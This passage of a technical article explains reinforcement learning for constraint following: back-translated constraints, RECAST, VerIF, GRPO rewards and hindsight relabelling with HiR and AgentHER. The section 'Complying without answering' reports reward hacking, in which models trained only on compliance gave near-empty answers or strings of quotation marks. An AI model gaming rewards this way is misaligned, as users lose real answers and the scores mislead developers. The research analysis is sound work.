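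Teachers have improved a great deal since these experiments, which makes replacing the response more attractive. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on writing documents under constraints and scored them by the weighted share of constraints they satisfied. GPT-5.5 averaged 96% when each constraint applied to a single section, but 71% when all of them applied to the whole document. The best model on whole documents, Kimi K3, averaged 84%.

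Most of RECAST's constraints apply to the whole response, so even a current teacher model would probably miss some of them. Rejecting responses that fail RECAST's validation functions, instead of relying on a vote among four models, would restore some of the accuracy RECAST loses by discarding the original response.

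## Extracted constraints in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses instead of imitating the seed response, so the seed's age, style and mistakes matter much less. Errors in describing the seed also matter less. For example, the pan response did not explain the reason for every step, so fine-tuning on it with the constraint "Explain the reason for every step" would teach the model to leave out reasons when asked for them. In reinforcement learning, the model can still learn to satisfy that constraint.

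The one remaining use of the seed response is to prove that a single text can satisfy all the constraints, if they describe it correctly. Developers who start from the constraints have to test whether any response can satisfy them. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, drops a conversation as probably unanswerable if none of four attempts passes its checks.

False constraints can still do harm if no text can satisfy them, as with CRAB's 15-character rule. The amount of harm depends on the reward.

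### RECAST's reward

Guo and colleagues continued training their fine-tuned RECAST models, rewarding each response by the share of constraints it met (its soft satisfaction rate). The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each response with the others in its group. The advantage of response i is (Rᵢ − μ) / σ, where Rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.

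This comparison cancels out constraints that every response satisfies or none can. If all 16 responses satisfy one of ten constraints, it adds 0.1 to every reward and to the mean, so no advantage changes. If no response can satisfy it, it adds nothing to any reward. With an all-or-nothing reward, however, one impossible constraint gives every response a zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

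The headline scores on RECAST-Test rose from 30.5% to 32.0% on Llama and from 31.3% to 32.3% on Qwen. Each is the average of three rates, which moved quite differently:

| Share of prompts with full compliance on | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, after RL | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged constraints | 70.0% | 70.0% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Rule-checked constraints | 12.5% | 15.0% | 13.0% | 15.8% |
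| All constraints | 9.1% | 10.9% | 9.6% | 10.1% |

Reinforcement learning didn't improve compliance with judged constraints on this test. The training log also shows little net gain in the reward for these constraints, which rose from 0.411 to 0.445 by step 100 but fell back to 0.415 by the end of training at step 200. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model first learned the easy judged constraints and then turned to the harder rule-checked ones.

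The gains in full compliance are also small. The scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests 200 prompts per level. If so, the Llama model fully complied with about 14 more of the 800 prompts, and the Qwen model with four more.

Results on other benchmarks were better. Full compliance on FollowBench rose by 4.7 points for Llama and 3.6 for Qwen, while IFEval scores rose by about one point or less. The average on the GPQA and MuSR reasoning tests, which had been low after fine-tuning on RECAST, rose by 2.6 points for Llama and 3.4 for Qwen.

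### VerIF: back-translated prompts without target responses

*VerIF* tests back-translated prompts on a larger scale. The researchers, including Qi, sampled 25,000 prompt–response pairs from the same four datasets as CRAB. Llama3.1-70B-Instruct inferred constraints from the responses, and scripts added the length constraints. The researchers used only the prompts, so they didn't need to generate or filter responses.

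The reasoning model QwQ-32B judges about 78% of the constraints, and code written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checks the rest. The researchers found almost no errors when they read the code. During training, the code gives a response 1 if it satisfies all the constraints checked by code and 0 otherwise. QwQ-32B scores the response the same way on all the other constraints, in a single pass. The reward is the average of the two scores, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

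The main experiment started from Tülu 3 SFT, the eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning only. The finished Tülu 3 model is a useful comparison. It also had preference training on about 271,000 pairs and its own reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Tülu 3 SFT | After VerIF | Finished Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, full compliance (strict) | 68.4% | 84.5% | 79.7% |
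| FollowBench, soft satisfaction rate | 62.0% | 68.6% | 70.3% |
| CFBench, full compliance | 63% | 72% | 72% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 7.9% | 22.0% | 39.9% |

The 16-point gain on IFEval is far beyond chance, and much larger than any gain from fine-tuning on CRAB over a fair control. A second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, gained about as much (59.9% to 75.6%). Scores on mathematics and general knowledge stayed level or rose slightly.

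These results show that back-translated prompts are good enough for reinforcement learning. The researchers didn't train on forward-generated prompts with the same reward, so we can't tell from these results whether back-translated prompts are better than others.

They did vary the reward, starting from Tülu 3 SFT each time:

| What the reward checks | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Code for rule-checked constraints, QwQ for judged ones | 84.5% | 72% |
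| QwQ for all constraints | 81.7% | 70% |
| Judged constraints only | 76.2% | 73% |
| Rule-checked constraints only | 74.7% | 59% |

When the reward included only rule-checked constraints, the model's CFBench score fell below the 63% it had before training. Judged constraints, for which back-translation relies on a teacher model, therefore seem worth including even though they are noisy.

Checking them takes a lot of compute, however. QwQ ran on eight H800 GPUs and took about 180 seconds to score a batch of 512 responses, roughly 80% of the time for each training step. The researchers trained a smaller judge on 130,000 of QwQ's judgments. It scored a batch in 120 seconds on one GPU, and the model trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval.

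#### Complying without answering

A reward for compliance alone doesn't require the model to answer the question. In one experiment, *LIFT* trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, a set of prompts with rule-checked constraints, and rewarded only compliance with those constraints. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 18. On a prompt that required nested quotation marks, the model earned the full reward with a string of numbers and quotation marks.

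*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) measured the same problem across five model configurations. Ordinary training raised constraint satisfaction from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100 but lowered response quality from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. With a reward calibrated against a reference, quality was 4.6, but constraint satisfaction rose only to 34.6.

VerIF's higher AlpacaEval score suggests that its model kept answering the questions. Its many judged constraints may have helped, since a string of quotation marks can't satisfy a constraint on the main theme. Back-translated prompts also come with a response that answers the request, which a developer could use as a reference for quality. (Constraints that copy phrases from that response carry their own risk, because the model can earn reward by pasting them in.)

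### Treating a failure as success at something else

All-or-nothing rewards can also leave a model with no successes to learn from when prompts contain many constraints. In *MDP-GRPO* (2026), the untrained model met every constraint in fewer than 10% of prompts that had four. At a 10% success rate, six independent attempts would all fail 53% of the time. Hindsight relabelling avoids this by replacing the goal an attempt missed with one it achieved.

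The idea comes from robotics. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right, so the player can learn from it how to hit that spot. The paper's algorithm stores each attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal that the attempt reached.

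They illustrated this with a row of n bits, where each action flips one bit and the learner earns a reward only for matching a target row. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so random attempts practically never succeed. A standard algorithm solved the task for up to 13 bits, and for up to 50 with relabelling. Relabelling also made it possible to train a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects with only a success-or-failure reward.

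This is easy when the goal is a position, because the program can read off where the puck ended up, but a language model needs a new instruction in words. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a script to rewrite the instruction according to whether the model's answer was right, then used supervised training on the result. On 12 reasoning tasks, FLAN-T5-large averaged about 68%, compared with 56% when it trained only on its correct answers. The new instruction reflected only whether the answer was correct, although a response to a prompt with many constraints has many more properties to describe.

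### Deleting the constraints a response missed

*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR) for such prompts. Suppose a prompt asks how to look after a cast-iron pan, with five constraints: fewer than 90 words, three paragraphs, a mention of rust, no exclamation marks and a friendly tone. The model writes a friendly 120-word response in three paragraphs that mentions rust and ends with "Enjoy your pan!"

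1. The checkers find that the response satisfies three of the five constraints. Its all-or-nothing reward is 0.
2. HiR keeps this example, with the full prompt and a reward of 0.
3. It makes a copy and deletes the word limit and the ban on exclamation marks from the prompt. The copy asks only for three paragraphs, a mention of rust and a friendly tone.
4. The response satisfies everything in the shortened prompt, so the copy gets a reward of 1. The model trains on both examples.

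The average-share reward would give this response 0.6. It would also give 0.6 to an unfriendly single paragraph of 80 words that mentions rust and has no exclamation marks, even though the two responses fail in different ways. HiR gives each response its own shortened prompt.

#### Which failures to replay

For each prompt, the model writes six responses, and HiR replays the two failures with the highest score

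F(y) = H(y) + λ × s(y).

Here s(y) is the share of constraints met and H(y) is the entropy of the response, which measures how uncertain the model was about each token. The weight λ starts at 2 and grows by 5% per training step. The rule therefore favours varied responses early in training and those closest to full compliance later.

Suppose response A has an entropy of 100 and meets 80% of the constraints, while B has an entropy of 120 and meets 60%. At the start, B scores higher, at 121.2 to A's 101.6. A overtakes B at about step 80, and by step 100, when λ is about 263, A scores 310 and B scores 278. As printed, H(y) is a sum over tokens, not an average, so the rule also favours long responses early on.

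#### A preference between prompts

Zhang and colleagues show that, with some simplifications, the training objective contains the term

α × P(y | q′) − β × P(y | q),

where q is the full prompt, q′ is the shortened one, and α and β are positive. Training raises the probability of the response under the shortened prompt and lowers it under the full one. Since the prompts differ only in the deleted constraints, the model has to use those constraints to tell them apart.

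I-ORPO, the method used on Suri, also compares one text under two prompts, but GPT-4-turbo invented the difference between those prompts, whereas in HiR the model's own mistakes determine it. But HiR's rewarded prompt is always the shorter one, so the model could take a shortcut and partly learn that responses are more acceptable when prompts are short.

#### Results and costs

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on about 17,000 prompts averaging seven constraints each. VerIF's prompts were one of several sources, so the results don't test back-translation separately. The table shows full compliance averaged over seven benchmarks, including IFEval and FollowBench.

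| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.8% | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 50.7% | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Average-share reward | 51.4% | 58.3% | 66.6% |
| Replay of randomly chosen responses | 53.2% | 60.9% | 68.0% |
| HiR | 55.0% | 61.9% | 69.0% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement over the starting models. HiR scored 2.4 to 3.6 points higher than training with the average-share reward, and at least half of that gain remained when replays were chosen at random. The selection rule added only 1.0 to 1.8 points. HiR beat both ordinary rewards on every benchmark for all three models, so the advantage is probably real, though the scores are averages over repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs.

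Some of the gains may be specific to the setup. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged compliance in both training and evaluation, so the models could have learned its preferences. The largest gains were on MulDimIF, whose training data was part of the mixture. None of the tests measures overall response quality, which a compliance reward can easily lower.

HiR appears to save some computation. The ordinary methods seem to have used eight new responses per prompt, while HiR used six new responses and two replayed ones, so it had a quarter fewer to generate and judge. It also reached higher scores after the same number of prompts, without producing longer responses. All the experiments ran on eight A100 GPUs, but Zhang and colleagues don't report total training times, so the overall saving is unknown.

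### Inferring a new task

Deleting constraints is safer than inferring new ones because the remaining constraints were already in the prompt and the checkers have confirmed that the response meets them. No teacher model has to describe the response. But deletion can't teach anything the prompt didn't mention. If the response happens to contain a useful table, HiR makes no use of it, whereas constraint back-translation could add a request for a table.

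Robotics researchers have begun to infer goals during training. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a vision-language model to describe what a robot did in a video of a failed attempt, then replaces the original instruction with that description.

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) goes further for AI agents and infers a whole new task, which makes it closer to instruction back-translation. For example, an agent may search seven suppliers and find only one just above the price limit. It has failed its task, but it has made a complete price comparison that another user might want. The method works on stored runs and uses supervised and preference training, not reinforcement learning.

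For each failed run, GPT-4o-mini writes a task that the run did accomplish, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checks it. The pipeline accepts the run only if both models' confidence is at least 50%. It accepted 71.5% of 3,000 failed runs from WebArena, a set of web tasks, and 75.5% of 5,000 from ToolBench, which tests the use of software tools. Relabelling the WebArena runs cost $2.98.

Three annotators found that 2.9% of the accepted WebArena tasks and 4.0% of the ToolBench tasks didn't fit their runs. With a single judge, the error rates were 5.9% and 7.7%. The samples are small. The WebArena figure of 2.9% is four errors in 137 tasks, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 7%. The annotators also judged more than a third of the tasks the filter rejected to be valid.

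On unseen WebArena tasks, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 17.8% of the time after training on successful runs alone and 26.5% with the relabelled failures added. Removing the confidence filter raised the error rate to 15.0% and cut success to 22.3%. Pairing the failed runs with random tasks still gave 20.4%, more than training on successes alone, so nearly a third of the gain may depend little on finding the right task.

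### Does relabelling reward easy partial success?

A response that satisfies only the easy constraints gets full reward once HiR deletes the hard ones. If a model can write three paragraphs but never uses the word "artist" 13 times, its replays will reward only the paragraphs. As printed, the algorithm could also replay a response that satisfies no constraints. The shortened prompt would then contain only the task, and the reward would be 1 whether or not the response carried it out.

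An average-share reward has a similar weakness. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) used prompts with two constraints and compared giving half a point for each one satisfied with giving a reward only when both were satisfied. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the all-or-nothing reward could teach both faster. In other cases with unequal constraints, the partial reward worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

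HiR has two safeguards. The failed response still gets a reward of 0 under the full prompt, and as λ grows, HiR increasingly favours near-complete responses. Zhang and colleagues found that a starting λ of 2 worked best and that very small or very large values gave worse results. This fits the idea that replaying too many low-compliance responses is harmful. But the paper gives only total scores for the ablations, so we can't tell whether the models learned the hard constraints or just became more reliable on the easy ones. Results for each constraint, grouped by how often the starting model satisfied it, would show which happened.

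Relabelling an agent's failed attempt at a difficult task may produce a trivial task. To avoid this, Ding told the relabelling model to match the complexity of the original task. The new tasks covered 14 of 18 types, compared with 11 for the successful runs, which is evidence that they were varied but not that they were difficult. When Ding repeated the process with the improved agent's own failures, success rose by only 1.4 points in the next round and 0.3 in the one after.

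Deletion also means that every replayed response breaks the constraints removed from its prompt. This is harmless if the removed constraint is a ban on exclamation marks, but if it is "be polite", the model gets full reward for a rude answer, even though most users would expect politeness without asking for it. A developer could prevent this by never deleting constraints that users take for granted.
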